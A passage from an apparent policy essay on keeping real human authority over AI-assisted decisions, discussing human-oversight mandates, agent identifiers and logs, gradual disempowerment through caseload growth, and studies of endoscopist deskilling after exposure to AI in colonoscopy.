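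Given these objections, the safeguard argument is strongest where the state uses force or can punish its opponents, and much weaker for a disputed blood test. O'Keefe's remedy also focuses on these state powers. Congress would prohibit most AI by default in functions such as criminal investigation, domestic intelligence and prosecution, then approve particular systems by statute, while many agencies would be entirely exempt. He acknowledges that this relies on a gridlocked legislature to make careful technical judgements.

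Kulveit and colleagues also propose mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, but they expect such rules to be mostly stopgaps. The incentive to evade a rule grows with the value of the efficiency it gives up. The claims contractor already has a strong incentive to evade the rules, and cheaper AI won't weaken it.

### Oversight that gives false comfort

Green shares many of these worries about government algorithms but thinks requiring human oversight can make matters worse. He examined 41 documents, including laws, bills, official guidance and manuals. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some emphasise people's discretion to override an algorithm, and some require "meaningful" oversight. He found little evidence that people could reliably do what any of these policies required. Agencies often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then rely on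 the same staff to catch its mistakes.

Green's second objection is that the promise of oversight makes a flawed system easier to approve. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular because there is no reason to use the scores if they never change a sentence, and the court's assurance is false if they do.

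Oversight can also create the kind of scapegoat that Elish described. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work. The same chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detectives should have investigated properly, but the department's leaders had chosen to give them the tool.

Green would make institutions justify using an algorithm before they adopt it. An agency would have to show in writing that the algorithm is trustworthy and suits the decision, and provide experimental evidence that its staff can oversee the algorithm. The public or an elected body would then have to approve. His model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval to use surveillance technology. Where an algorithm is reliable and a decision needs little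 discretion, he would let the algorithm make most or all of the decision. The claims programme could use this process to propose openly that AI decide routine claims.

Institutions can also rubber-stamp decisions, as a council does when it approves a 300-page report without reading it. Like the claims reviewer, it approves what it hasn't checked, but for thousands of cases at once, and the software may change the following month. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) offers a partial answer from administrative law. Courts often can't judge whether an expert agency reached the right answer, but they can check that it considered the whole record and gave its true reasons. A council could demand the same, though an agency can now have an AI write any number of plausible reasons.

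Green's case against human oversight also depends on how well people could perform it under better conditions. He calls this an open empirical question and mentions promising methods, such as having people record a preliminary decision first. His evidence justifies making agencies prove that oversight works, but it doesn't show that oversight can never work.

### Identifiers and action logs

Regulators could also try to make delegation visible without limiting how much people may delegate. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes several ways to do this, including agent identifiers and activity logs. An identifier shows people that they are dealing with an AI agent, and can also indicate which system it is and who is responsible for it. A log records what the agent received and produced, which tools it used and when.

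If the claims contractor's agent sent refusal letters by itself, its log would show that no human had intervened between the recommendation and the letter. A claimant could trace the refusal to the contractor even if the letter came from a software supplier's account. When several agents handle a claim, the logs could also show which one introduced an error. Such logs are a considerable improvement over a file with only a name and a licence number.

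Identifiers and logs don't capture reliance on AI outside the logged system. If a reviewer asks a chatbot on her phone, the log will show a decision made without AI. She might also read a summary that a colleague generated elsewhere, or learn from experience which claims the AI refuses and start refusing them herself. Strict logging may even encourage reviewers to use outside chatbots if they know that the official tool records every click. A regulator can therefore trust a log that shows an AI agent acting alone more than one that shows no AI use.

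### The proxies and real authority

The table compares what rules based on each observable signal do for the three conditions of real authority.

| What the rule targets | Understanding | Freedom to refuse | Effect on the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful outcomes | Encourages study only where it prevents costly errors | Can weaken it, because disagreeing with the AI may look worse in court | None, since damages are the same whoever decided |
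| A licensed signature | No evidence that the signer read the file | A formal right, which an employer can make costly to use | Strong in law, because nothing can proceed without a signature |
| Purchasing records | Paid hours show whether anyone had time to study | A contract can forbid penalties, but invoices don't reveal them | A contract can require that overrides take effect |
| Computing use | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
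| Agent identifiers and logs | Can show that someone opened the file | Can show refusals, but not what happened to the person afterwards | Can show whether an override took effect |

Of these rules, sign-off gives the human the most influence over the outcome. But a reviewer who doesn't understand the claim has no reason to use her veto. Baum and Laux distinguish intervening before a decision takes effect from reviewing it later, which can change only future decisions. An audit a month after a claim is decided may improve the programme, but it doesn't give that claimant a human decision.

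These rules protect freedom to refuse the least, because it depends on pay, workload and what managers say in private. The claims programme could check it more directly by looking at what happened to the reviewers who overruled the AI most often. If the contractor stopped giving them work even though most of their corrections were right, the remaining reviewers probably know that overruling the AI can lose them work.

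### When every decision passes

The conditions for real authority apply to one decision at a time, so people can meet them in any given case and still lose control overall. Suppose the contractor keeps one honest, competent reviewer, lets her examine any claim she likes and always accepts her decision. If an inspector picks a claim at random and asks whether she could have studied it and overruled the AI, she can truthfully say yes, whichever claim it is. But she has time to study only 32 of the day's 1,000 claims, so the AI settles at least 968.

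Human authority can also decline gradually. If the contractor raises each reviewer's caseload by 10% every quarter, the review time per claim falls from 15 minutes to 13.6 after the first increase and to about a minute and a half after six years. An auditor who compares each quarter only with the one before will never see a fall of more than about 9%.

By then, the programme may be unable to reverse the change. The contractor has dismissed most of its reviewers, and fewer people have trained for a job that seemed likely to disappear. Kulveit and colleagues call it "anticipatory disinvestment" when people and firms stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace. The programme still has the legal right to switch the AI off, but doing so would leave claims undecided.

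### Unaided skill in colonoscopy

The reviewers who remain may also get worse at deciding without AI. The best-known evidence comes from the four Polish centres mentioned earlier. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months or so before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after, when the centres used it on some days and not others. The 19 doctors were all experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

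Their detection rate fell from 28.4% in 795 examinations before the AI arrived to 22.4% in 648 examinations on AI-free days afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. On days with AI, the rate was 25.3%, higher than on AI-free days but no higher than before the AI arrived. If the effect is real, trials that compare patients examined with and without AI over the same period may exaggerate the benefit of AI, because exposure to AI has made the comparison group's results worse.

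The study has several weaknesses. The total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. A heavier workload or different patients might explain part of the fall. The centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls, which could happen if those rates had been high by chance. The doctors found about as many advanced growths per examination as before. Doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience also seem unlikely to lose their skill in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to AI may be less motivated and focused without it, which could happen much faster than a loss of skill.

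A Norwegian trial found no clear evidence, after adjustment for differences between patients, that using AI had lastingly raised or lowered the rate at which doctors found polyps. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 doctors and 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped, a difference that could easily be chance. Among less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards.

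These results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the harm may be temporary. The studies also counted different things, and three of the seven less experienced Norwegian doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase. Pedersen and colleagues discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that AI raised detection at every skill level in an American study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies. That is good for patients, but the finding concerns how doctors perform while using AI.

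Scientific American reports that Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and Norwegian studies, said there is no established solution to the loss of skill. The Polish doctors regularly worked days without AI, and their results on those days were worse than before AI was introduced, so occasional practice without AI may not preserve claims reviewers' skills either.

### What adoption figures leave out

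Governments and companies can easily count how many people use AI and how often. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues that these counts don't distinguish uses that give people more control from uses that give them less. A programmer who has AI write all her code may control more than before if she still determines what the software does. But if someone had a remote control for the whole universe and didn't know what the buttons did, they would have gained very little control.

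The post suggests interviewing AI users about whether they feel disempowered and checking whether they can predict what a system will do. It also proposes sending human overseers examples that they should flag, like the planted errors described earlier. One commenter replies that such examples mostly test for expected failures. They can miss cases where an organisation receives a correct warning and does nothing, perhaps because it is worried about liability.

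Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking whole institutions, with measures such as the share of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI. This would measure human authority more directly than adoption rates do, but companies would have to report who really made each decision. A company could count a decision as human-made whenever a person's name was on the approval.

The claims programme could instead switch the AI off for a day without warning and measure how many claims its contractor can decide properly, checking a sample of the decisions. A contractor with 32 reviewers could decide all 1,000 claims, while one that had kept a single signer would manage 32. This would show how many people can still do the work, but not whether the 32 reviewers use their own judgement on ordinary days.
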